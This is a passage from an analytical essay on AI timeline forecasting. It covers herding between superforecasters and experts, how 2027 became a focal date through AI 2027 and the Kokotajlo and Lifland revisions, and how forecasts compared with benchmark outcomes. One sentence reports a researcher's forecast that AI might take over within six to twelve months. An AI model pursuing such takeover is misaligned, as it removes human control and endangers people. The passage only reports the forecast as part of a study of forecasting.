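The organisers offered prizes for persuasive explanations, so participants had a reason to share their evidence as well as their numbers. Superforecasters and experts remained far apart, though they should have ended up closer together if they were prone to herding or had only lacked each other's information. The median superforecaster gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed by 2050, and the median expert gave 45.5%.

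The result counts against the idea that AI forecasters drift towards whatever numbers they see. Participants saw the other side's forecasts and reasons over several months, and mostly kept their own forecasts. However, they knew they belonged to different groups. A superforecaster might reasonably think her record justified discounting a specialist's worries, and an expert might think the same about a generalist's doubts. Members of the same circle may influence one another more easily than members of rival groups do, and the gap between groups doesn't measure that influence.

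By 2026, the gap between experts and superforecasters had disappeared on a comparable question. In LEAP, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100. If it did, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Half of 80% gives a rough 40% chance of AGI by 2050 for the experts and by 2047 for the superforecasters. The experts' figure is close to their 2022 figure, while the superforecasters' has about doubled.

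Differences between the two surveys could explain part of the change. LEAP recruited its own panel and defined AGI by professional tasks and a majority vote of the panellists, not by one philosopher's opinion. Still, the comparison suggests that months of argument moved superforecasters less than the following four years did. ChatGPT came out a few weeks after the tournament ended. New evidence is the simplest explanation for the change, although superforecasters also spent those years reading the experts' views.

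### The same panel, nine months later

LEAP allows a closer look because the Forecasting Research Institute plans to question the same people for three years. So far it has repeated only one long-term question, which is about the size of AI's impact by 2040, not a date. Panellists assign probabilities to the levels of the Technological Richter Scale, devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Credit cards, as a technology of the decade, are at level 7, electricity is at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10.

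The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 264 experts and superforecasters answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026. Of these, 74% stayed within one point of their first forecast, 15% rose by more than a point and 11% fell by more than a point. Even a change within one point can be large, since one point on the scale separates electricity from agriculture. The larger changes went in both directions, as one would expect if some respondents could not reproduce their earlier answer.

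Both groups' averages nevertheless rose, and the superforecasters' average rose about twice as much as the experts'. In 2025, 38% of superforecasters, the largest share, thought a "technology of the decade" was the most likely outcome. In 2026, the largest share, 43%, thought a "technology of the century" was most likely. The share of experts who thought this most likely grew from 38% to 53%.

The experts' average rose by 0.20. It would have fallen if the two groups had only been moving towards each other, so something else must have pushed both groups upwards. The figures are still compatible with some mutual influence. For example, if news about AI alone would have raised everyone by 0.3 points, and each group also closed about a quarter of the 0.36 gap between them, the experts would rise by about 0.2 and the superforecasters by about 0.4, as they did. The figures would be the same if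 superforecasters had responded more strongly to the news and neither group had influenced the other.

Answers from members of the public partly test whether panellists were drifting towards the experts. The public started furthest from the experts, with the lowest average, 7.18, but rose by only 0.07. Whatever moved the superforecasters affected people who follow AI closely, or who trust experts, much more than everyone else. The organisers could narrow down the cause by withholding earlier results from a randomly chosen half of the panel before repeating a question.

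### Language models as a common adviser

Since late 2022, forecasters have also been able to consult the same few language models. If many do so, they could make similar errors even without reading each other's forecasts. Spiro found no significant sign of this on Metaculus, but the study covered questions on all subjects, not just AI timelines.

GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro make similar mistakes. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and all three pairs of models fell between 0.74 and 0.82. The models might have seen some of the outcomes in their training data, so Spiro removed the 27% of questions on which all three were confident and right. The average barely changed, at 0.78.

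Metaculus users would have forecast poorly if they had copied these three models. The models' Brier scores were between 0.161 and 0.183, about twice the community prediction's 0.084, and all three overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

To see whether users had copied the models' answers anyway, Spiro took community predictions from just before November 1, 2022, and just after February 1, 2023, and estimated how far each had moved towards the eventual outcome and towards the models' answers. The crowd closed about 6% of its distance from the outcome, a clear effect, but only about 2% of its distance from the models, which is not distinguishable from zero (the uncertainty ranges from 3% in the opposite direction to 7%). If the crowd was at 30% and the models at 70%, it would have moved about one percentage point towards the models, and probably no more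 than three.

So any influence in that period was small, and the study had too few questions to detect it reliably. A bigger limitation is that the period ended two months after ChatGPT's launch, when few forecasters can have regularly consulted a chatbot. The three models Spiro tested did not yet exist, so their answers are a proxy for those of an earlier, weaker system. The result is therefore weak evidence about any influence in 2026, when more than a billion people use AI.

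Another comparison looked at which subjects people and models get wrong. Across five subject areas, the correlation between the crowd's errors and the models' errors was 0.87 before ChatGPT's launch and −0.28 afterwards. If people had begun copying the models, the correlation should have risen. Spiro suggests that the models had learned human biases from their training data. However, correlations based on five points are very unstable, and only 60 of the questions came from the later period.

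Language models can also affect AI timelines through the documents that forecasters and officials read. Sarma and colleagues disclose that GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 drafted most of their RAND review. The human researchers checked the citations, corrected factual errors and say they watched for blind spots the models might share. Using models from three companies would do little to prevent such blind spots if these newer models' errors are as closely correlated as those of the three models Spiro tested.

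## The year 2027 as a focal date

The surveys of researchers never gave a date close to 2027. Their latest dates for human-level AI were 2047 and 2050. The head of one AI company and a scenario by a handful of forecasters brought 2027 into the debate. Two of those forecasters have since published their past forecasts, with reasons, so readers can trace how they moved towards the date, away from it and back again.

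### Where the date came from

In January 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thought AI could surpass human intelligence by 2027. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, a phrase Amodei had used for systems smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research gave the company some credit for making a prediction at all, tried to restate it precisely enough to be proved wrong, and judged it unlikely to come true. Other company heads were less specific. Kokotajlo and colleagues introduced their scenario by citing a five-year prediction, which any year up to 2030 would satisfy.

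Kokotajlo cannot have taken 2027 from Amodei's statement, because it had already been his median forecast for two years. In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Eli Lifland collected every median date that he and Kokotajlo could document for AGI, defined as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's median fell from about 2070 in 2018 to 2029 in 2021, and to 2027 in December 2022, soon after he joined OpenAI. He may have learned something there about the technology or absorbed his new colleagues' expectations.

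| When | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 | 31 years |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 | 21 years |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | 11 years |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 | 5 years |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | 3 years |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | 5 years |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 | 4 years |

The gap between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts shrank from 31 years to three by the time they published *AI 2027*, almost entirely because Lifland changed his. This is consistent with Lifland deferring to Kokotajlo, but also with Kokotajlo having been right early and Lifland catching up as the evidence came in.

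Lifland's account of his own forecasts includes both evidence and the influence of other people. In 2021 he deliberately discounted short timelines because he thought people who work on AI safety were a self-selected group inclined to favor them. In 2022 he moved his forecast ten years earlier because AI had beaten his predictions on two benchmarks, one of them in mathematics. In mid-2024 he moved it from 2038 to 2035. He says he forgets why, but thinks it was at least partly from "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines". Very few forecasters have admitted to this kind of influence in writing. By the end of that year he again had evidence, from early results of the team's own forecasting model and from better scores than he expected on a test of AI research skills.

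Other forecasters also influenced Kokotajlo. In February 2025 he moved his forecast from 2027 to 2028, mainly because an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic had convinced him.

### A scenario with a year in its title

When *AI 2027* came out that April, neither man's median forecast was 2027. In the scenario, AI coding agents start to speed up AI research substantially during 2027, AI passes human level in the middle of the year, and superintelligence follows by early 2028. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said he and his co-authors wrote it because they thought there were no good scenarios that played events all the way through.

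On launch day, Scott Alexander, one of the authors, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion, the point at which AI research speeds itself up, had slipped to 2028 while they were writing. They kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, "and because it would be annoying to change". The other authors had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast outcome.

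*AI 2027* kept its date because the team had begun the first draft in January 2024, when Kokotajlo's median was still 2027, and a story told month by month is hard to shift by a year. But the effect on readers was the same as if the team had insisted on 2027. The original site mentioned only in a footnote that the scenario depicted "something like our mode". The technology news site DIGIT reported simply that the scenario predicted AI able to automate AI research within two years. In November 2025 the team moved the explanation from the footnote to the opening page.

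### Later dates in 2025

Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts further from 2027 during the rest of 2025. By August, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was the end of 2029. He announced it after a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, whose view he recommended. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) shows the kind of calculation involved. It estimates that if time horizons kept doubling every 170 days, AI would reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks in about four years. Lifland moved his forecast from 2031 to 2033 in July after correcting mistakes in the team's model, some of which a critic had found.

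At the end of December the team replaced that model. The change was large. With Lifland's median parameters, the old model put the arrival of a "superhuman coder" in January 2027, and the new one put it in December 2031. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) breaks down the five years:

- about two years because AI would speed up AI research less, before full automation of coding, than the old model had assumed. The old model had left out diminishing returns to research and contained a bug
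- about one year from slower projected growth in computing power and staff
- about one year from counting the computing power that experiments need, which the old model had ignored
- about one year from revised parameters, of which 0.6 years came from time horizons growing more slowly than the old model had predicted.

Most of the delay therefore came from a better model of the same world, and only a small part from AI disappointing anyone.

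The *Guardian* ran a headline about a leading expert delaying his timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity, and *Inc* ran one about an expert who had predicted the end of humanity in 2027 and was now changing his timeline. The AI Futures Project objected that several articles compared the old most likely year with the new median, which made a delay of about two and a half years in Kokotajlo's median look like three and a half. Some also attributed Lifland's dates to Kokotajlo, because the team's website displayed Lifland's parameters by default. Even the articles announcing the delay repeated the year 2027, which reporters had come to use as the reference point for changes in the forecasts.

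Kokotajlo was uneasy about the new model because it clashed with his intuition, which was still that events would follow the scenario a year or two late, but he mostly went with the model. He also wrote that he ought to err on the side of caution, which for him meant later dates, and that he had private information pointing to earlier ones. He expected his next update to be towards shorter timelines. By the test of predictable revisions, his published date was therefore slightly too late, and any shading would have been away from 2027.

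### Earlier dates in 2026

His next three updates did go that way. They concern different milestones. An automated coder could replace a company's software engineers, while a superhuman AI researcher must also be able to replace the best human researchers.

| Update | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | New model |
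| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 | Two more methods of forecasting |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

In April the AI Futures Project listed its reasons for moving its forecast earlier. METR had revised its measurements, three new models had continued the fast trend, and both forecasters had shortened their estimates of the doubling time, Kokotajlo from 5.5 months to four. He had also cut the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because a new Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. At a steady four-month doubling, that cut alone would bring the date forward by about six months, a third of his total shift. The team also gave some weight to the opinions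 of researchers they respected at AI companies, who were still predicting early automation, in private as well as in public. The team reasoned that if nobody at the companies expected an automated coder by 2029, that would be good evidence against one, so the fact that some do is slight evidence for one. The logic is sound, but these companies employ thousands of researchers, and a few of them will always expect almost any outcome.

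The press covered this revision better. AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) named the milestone and gave both men's old and new dates.

In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario's 2027 begins 21 months after publication. At 65% speed those 21 months take 32, so the events it places at the start of 2027 would happen in December 2027, and those at the end of 2027 in mid-2029. By August they were also using the scenario as a forecasting tool. They put the pace at 70–90%, and at 75% they expected an automated coder in mid-2027. Kokotajlo called the agreement with his other methods an "interesting convergence".

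The 65% figure is less informative than it sounds, because the method takes the scenario's sequence of events as given and measures only how fast the world is moving through it. Even at half speed, the method would put the start of the takeoff in October 2028. A commentator at Second Thoughts pointed out that the figure came largely from measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. On the measure closest to the scenario's argument, how much AI was speeding up software research, its authors estimated the speedup at 17% of what they had predicted.

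In August, the forecasters agreed to predict what would happen if development went as fast as was technically feasible. Previously, some had allowed for governments or companies slowing it down, and others had not. The new question is clearer, but the change can only make dates earlier, so it may account for part of any shift since April.

### November 2026

In early November METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic, for which it had seen internal data and interviewed staff. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kokotajlo's change of mind, reports the figures. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had been gaining about 29 points a year on a combined index of tests, up from about 15. METR estimated the speed-up at 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how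 hard the test questions were. It guessed that by October 2026 AI itself was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up.

Lifland and colleagues estimated from this that AI had made progress roughly 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, since progress was 1.9 times the old rate and 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They calculated that it put reality five months ahead of the scenario. When they kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's figure, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Five simpler extrapolations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. They titled the post *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All* because Kokotajlo's median had moved away from 2027 in early 2025. Lifland's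 median for AGI had never been as early as 2027.

These five or six methods are not independent. The most important ones use METR's estimate, and others use Anthropic's own reports about its staff, so nearly everything depends on evidence from one company in one year. Anthropic had also removed much of the supporting evidence from the public version. According to 凤凰网, this included the evidence for METR's view that faster growth in computing power could not explain the speed-up. Outsiders who changed their forecasts were deferring to METR's judgment of documents they could not read, although METR had good access.

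### Other people's dates

Several other forecasters changed their dates in the same fortnight. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Croxton (2026), *'I was seriously wrong'*, an article with a headline about experts expecting superintelligent AI as soon as next year. According to Longterm Wiki, Sentinel tries to spot global catastrophes early by using AI to filter millions of news items a week and having skilled forecasters assess what is left. A group that works this way will react quickly to important news, and will also see how other forecasters have reacted.

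*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected more revised forecasts. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought AI might take over within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the revisions but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worried that some people were starting to treat 2027 as the baseline. He also complained that many of the forecasters were correcting their earlier failure to listen, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing this acceleration for months.

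The *State of AI Report 2026*, an annual industry review, shows how people can repeat the year 2027 without making a specific forecast. It includes an "AGI 2027" prediction but does not define AGI. A reader could say the prediction has already come true under one of the looser definitions in use, but not under ESPAI's definition of HLMI.

Forecasters also use Kokotajlo and Lifland themselves as reference points. A commenter on the April update first placed their own views between "Daniel's" and "Eli's", closer to one on some milestones and to the other on others. After working through their own numbers more carefully, the commenter decided that they were instead close to Lifland on both main milestones, and that their views were not very stable.

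### Attraction or evidence

The argument that 2027 is a focal date rests on its persistence in headlines and other people's predictions for more than a year when none of the people behind AI 2027 had a median for AGI in that year. In 2026, when their forecasts moved to earlier dates, they converged on 2027, and the title of the announcement referred to the original scenario. In August, Lifland gave a 50% chance of an automated coder by January 2030. Three months later he joined a forecast that a harder milestone would probably be reached in 2027.

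Lifland's last move is weaker evidence of herding than it looks. His August forecast was very wide, with a 10% chance of an automated coder by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would take until after October 2070. Someone that uncertain should move a long way when a new measurement rules out many of the slow possibilities, and further than someone like Kokotajlo, who already thought them unlikely. Forecasters who update similar models on the same measurement will end up close together even without social pressure.

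The revisions in 2025 are harder to square with an attachment to 2027. The authors' reputations were tied to the year, yet they publicly moved away from it and drew mocking headlines. Other well-known forecasters have changed their dates far less. Since 1999, the inventor Ray Kurzweil has predicted human-level AI by 2029, and since 2001, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg has given even odds of it by 2028. Kokotajlo also wrote in December 2025 that he would shorten his timelines if benchmark growth continued or sped up and AI revenue at least quadrupled in 2026, and lengthen them if revenue only doubled. Benchmark growth kept its pace, and the following April he shortened his timelines, consistent with what he had written.

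Kokotajlo does seem to have been slow to update. Since 2018 his dates have moved earlier four times in a row, then later four times, then earlier at all three updates of 2026. If each move had been equally likely to go either way, 11 moves would include two or fewer reversals about one time in 18. Eleven moves are not many, and Lifland had to infer the earliest dates from other probabilities. But the pattern fits Mowshowitz's complaint better than it fits a pull towards 2027, which would have made him move quickly towards that year and reluctantly away from it.

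The dates other people chose also suggest that 2027 itself was not the attraction. Sentinel, Patel and Mowshowitz shifted in the same direction within days of the same report, but settled on different years. That looks more like a response to shared evidence, perhaps with some deference to METR and to one another. Agreement on 2027 is much tighter inside the AI Futures Project, where the evidence cannot rule out mutual influence because the forecasters share a model and write the forecast together.

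An organiser could test whether forecasters favour 2027 because it is famous by asking half of a group for a calendar year and the other half for a number of months. If the test were run in December 2026, forecasters who were only extrapolating a trend should give equivalent answers to either question. Those drawn to 2027 by its fame would be more likely to choose it when asked for a year.

METR's estimate offers another test. If later work lowered its estimate of the speed-up from 1.9 to 1.1, the lowest of METR's recalculations, the part due to AI would shrink from about 1.7 to less than 1.1, and the argument for 2027 would lose most of its support. Forecasters who had followed the evidence should then return to roughly their August dates, and those who stayed at 2027 would need another reason for doing so.

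How forecasters revise their dates during 2027, which is less than a month away, will also be a test of whether they are attached to the year. If the expected progress does not arrive, a forecaster following the evidence should gradually move to later dates as the months pass. One attached to 2027 would keep the date until the year was nearly over, or would keep it and weaken the milestone, as climate scientists kept the range of 1.5 to 4.5 °C while its meaning changed. Outsiders would notice a change to the milestones "automated coder" and "superhuman AI researcher" because their definitions are precise, but anyone who predicted only "AGI 2027" could declare success or postpone the date at will.

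## Forecasts compared with what happened

Nobody can yet score a forecast of when AGI will arrive, but the same groups have forecast test scores, company revenues and mathematical proofs, and people can now check those forecasts. If forecasters' errors are independent, some forecasts will be too high and others too low, but if the forecasters all extrapolate the same outdated trend, nearly all the forecasts will be too low, and so will their average.

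The best evidence would come from many questions whose outcomes have separate causes, but most resolved questions about AI depend on the same few advances in language models.

### Mathematics and coding tests

Participants in the XPT made their last forecasts in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of the 172 questions whose outcomes were known by 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the AI results that occurred.

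| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results had been independent, the chance of all four would have been 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and 1 in 500 by the experts'. But better language models drove all four. If they were bound to occur together, the chance of all four was the lowest of the four probabilities, which was 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts. The four misses may therefore be little more evidence of poor forecasting than one miss would be.

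Across all the resolved questions, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's, but it did not beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend.

LEAP's panellists also underestimated AI progress on FrontierMath, a set of several hundred original problems that can take expert mathematicians hours or days. In summer 2025, Murphy and colleagues told them that the best score so far on its first three tiers was 19%, and asked them to forecast the best score any AI would reach. Todd reports the later scores.

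| By the end of | Median expert | Median expert's middle 50% range | Median member of the public | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 31% | 23–41% | 27% | 40% |
| 2027 | 55% | 38–70% | 38% | 94% by September 2026 |
| 2030 | 75% | 52–93% | 50% | 94% by September 2026 |

At least three-quarters of the experts gave a central forecast for 2025 below the actual score. If their errors had been independent and centred on the truth, about half would have done so. By September 2026 the best score had passed the top of the median expert's range for 2030. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a revised set of problems, so scores from different years may not be exactly comparable. However, the revision is unlikely to explain a gap of this size.

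In late 2025 the panel forecast scores on the hardest part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader of the report commented that the model had solved five of the 15 problems, while each of the previous best models had solved one. With so few problems, luck alone typically moves a score by about 12 points. Todd, however, gives a best score of 53% by the end of 2025, which luck is unlikely to explain.

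### Errors in the starting figure

One group predicted test scores much more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on a survey of 421 people, whom the AI Digest website recruited through its newsletter and social media. Most were early in their careers, and half expected HLMI by 2030.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Figure supplied | Median forecast | Outcome |
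|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

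On the five tests, two median forecasts were well below the outcome, one was above it and two were almost exact. This is closer to the scatter expected from independent errors. But the forecasts depended heavily on the latest published score. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before OpenAI's o3 model raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%, and about 10% above it afterwards.

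The 24% given to AI Digest's respondents came from OpenAI's own testing. Epoch AI, whose tests decided the outcome, measured o3 at 18.7% at most. The respondents therefore started from a figure that was too high, which may have helped them reach the right answer. A few months later, LEAP's experts started from 19% and forecast 31%. Both groups' medians were between 1.6 and 1.7 times the figure they were given, although the AI Digest group was forecasting further ahead. The difference between their forecasts may be due as much to the questionnaires as to their opinions about AI.

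The revenue figure in the AI Digest survey was out of date because its number for OpenAI came from August 2024. By December the total was about $6.4 billion. If respondents had applied the same growth to that figure, their median forecast would have been about $22 billion, so the old figure accounts for up to 40% of the forecast error. The rest arose because revenue grew almost fivefold in a year, while many respondents had expected it to double or triple.

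In LEAP's question about generative AI at work, most panellists expected AI to assist 4% of American work hours by the end of 2025, double the starting figure of 2%. The outcome was 5.7%. A later version of the study behind the question revised the starting figure to about 4%, which means the share grew about 1.4 times. Panellists therefore overestimated growth, but their forecast was still too low because the starting figure they were given was too low. The revised starting figure is uncertain, with a range from 1.6% to 6.6%.

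### The time horizon of 1.5 hours

A correct starting figure can also pull a whole panel in one direction. In the survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute told LEAP panellists that the time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. Their median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos, about what forecasters had expected by December.

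Panellists could have reached these answers by careful extrapolation or by anchoring, starting from 1.5 hours and adjusting upwards by too little. With 8.4 months left in the year, METR's original doubling time of seven months gives 1.5 × 2^(8.4/7), or 3.4 hours, which was the median expert's answer. The superforecasters' median implies a doubling time of 6.9 months, and the public's implies 8.4 months.

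Some people expected a faster trend. The independent analysis *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates a recent doubling time of about 4.3 months, which would give 5.8 hours by the end of the year. Todd, a panelist, forecast 6 hours and in October thought that was on track. So the 1.5-hour figure did not prevent a higher forecast from someone who believed in the faster trend.

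The panel's forecasts for an eight-hour time horizon make the simple trend explanation less convincing. At a doubling time of seven months, AI would go from 1.5 to 8 hours by September 2027. The median superforecaster said 2028, which is fairly close, but the median expert said 2030. For AI to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 but 8 hours only in 2030, the doubling time would have to rise from seven months to at least 29. Some experts may have expected such a slowdown. Others may have adjusted upwards from 1.5 hours for one question and picked a plausible year for the other, without checking that the two answers agreed.

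The starting figure probably mattered more than the choice of trend. If panellists had started from 3.1 hours on 8 May and still assumed a doubling time of seven months, they would have forecast about 6.7 hours for the end of the year, almost twice their actual answer. If they had started from 1.5 hours and used the faster trend, their forecast would have been about 70% higher. Panellists reasonably started from the latest published figure, but because they all did so, one new model made nearly all of their forecasts look too low. The organisers could measure the effect of the starting figure by showing some panellists only the current value and others the whole history of time horizons.

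### Solving a famous problem

The largest miss was in research mathematics. In the ESPAI survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. The 2023 survey had put this 27 years away, in 2050, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, so the date had if anything moved later. In September 2026, about 28 years before the 2024 median forecast, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations for fluid flow. By October, Todd reports, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

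The researchers were less pessimistic about some tasks than others. Grace and colleagues report that in 2023 their combined forecast gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI would build a payment site from scratch and write a song indistinguishable from a popular musician's new release.

Forecasters with better incentives also found the mathematics question difficult. The median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance of a solution by 2040. If the chance were the same every year, 60% over 15 years would be about 6% a year, so a solution within about a year was a surprise. The forecast still looks much better than ESPAI's 2054, and the solution does not contradict it. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027, having expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster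 Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a superforecaster said the Millennium question had not felt harder than others, although the interviewer noted that there was little to go on beyond one solved problem out of seven. Forecasters may therefore misjudge how uncertain they should be if they go by how hard a question feels.

### Todd's comparison of forecasters

In October 2026, Todd, who writes about AI timelines, published a comparison of forecasts with about 18 months of AI progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI the most, and that experts had underestimated it less. He found company leaders slightly too optimistic, and suggests that a reader would have done well to assume that whatever the leaders expected in six months would take six to 18 months. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue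 of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it reached $100 billion by July. Todd also ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts.

The outcomes fell within his ranges for three of his formal forecasts, and two forecasts were much too slow. He forecast a FrontierMath score of 97% for 2030, a higher score than most panellists expected, but AI came close to it more than three years early. His median revenue forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026 may have been too optimistic.

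He gives two main reasons why his forecasts were too slow. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would last or fall back to the older trend. He often chose a forecast halfway between the two, and the faster trend continued. He also misjudged how steady progress affects test scores. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so an equal step from 10% would reach 20%, but he had tended to think of it as a rise to 12%. He says his forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025.

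Another forecaster, who now works at METR, made almost the same mistake in January 2026. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the longest time horizon at 50% success was then about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. The forecaster predicted 24 hours to allow for a possible speed-up, but by early March thought this much too low. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), by the same forecaster, revisits a prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. The prediction at first seemed to have failed, but the case proved more ambiguous on inspection.

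Choosing a forecast between two trends is reasonable when the evidence fits both. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* compares four models that fit past time horizons equally well but give very different forecasts. People who hedged in the same way from the same data would all have forecast too low, whether or not they had talked to one another.

Todd's ranking covers a short period in which progress sped up, which favours people who habitually predict fast progress, so it may not show who has the best judgment about AGI. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 scored slightly worse on the tests than those who expected it later, though the difference could easily be due to chance. The XPT's organisers found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on resolved questions and their views on long-term risks.

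### What forecasters got right

Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and so far it has had little. They deserve some credit, but less than they would for correctly forecasting a large change, because economic totals usually move slowly. Partly for this reason, an algorithm that always predicted no change outperformed individual forecasters in the XPT.

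Forecasters have also overestimated some kinds of change. XPT participants expected clean technology to improve much faster than it did. Domain experts' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters' was 0.32 million, but machines captured only 0.01 million. AI Digest respondents expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, and about 0.6% did. These errors were also shared, but they were in the opposite direction from those about AI's abilities.

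Earlier records are mixed. In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the 32 milestones in the 2016 ESPAI survey and judged that researchers had got the overall pace of progress "just right". An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that Metaculus users had underestimated progress on AI tests, even in a tournament with cash prizes. Underestimation is therefore common but not universal, and moving every AI forecast earlier by the same amount would make some forecasts less accurate.

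### Narrow ranges and copying

In the AI Digest survey, more than a third of respondents also gave ranges that they thought were 80% likely to contain the outcome. The ranges contained it 87% of the time for SWE-bench Verified, 70% for Cybench and 58% for revenue. The average over seven questions was 77%, close to the target. A low score on one question does not prove overconfidence, because everyone was forecasting the same outcome, and a surprising one could fall outside many sensible ranges at once. An average over many questions is more informative, but seven is a small number.

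Murphy and colleagues estimated that about half of the total variation in LEAP's forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. A typical expert's range was therefore only about 70% as wide as one that reflected the whole panel's views. Even that wider range doesn't account for mistakes the whole panel shares, such as trusting a trend that has already changed. The FrontierMath scores and the time horizons suggest that such mistakes can be as large as the disagreements within the panel.

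Shared underestimation does not show that forecasters copied one another. In LEAP's first survey, panellists had no earlier panel results to copy, and they still underestimated FrontierMath. ESPAI respondents answered alone, and most missed the date of the mathematical breakthrough by decades. Murphy and colleagues analysed the written reasons for FrontierMath forecasts and found that people with high forecasts cited recent progress, while people with low forecasts cited a shortage of training data or the limits of current systems. These reasons are about the technology, but people do not always notice or admit when other people's opinions have influenced them.

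Copying affects how close forecasts are to one another, but it does not determine whether they are too high or too low. Someone who copied the heads of AI companies in 2025 would have forecast the next 18 months better than someone who copied the superforecasters.

*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the spread of superforecasters' answers to two long-range AI questions shrank by about 40% during the tournament, while the spread among domain experts grew. AI's later test scores surprised the superforecasters more than the domain experts. The superforecasters may have converged by following one another, or by persuading one another with arguments that seemed sound in 2022. The comparison is weak because only five to nine domain experts answered the two questions, and neither question was about the tests.

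## How policymakers use timeline forecasts, and how to read agreement

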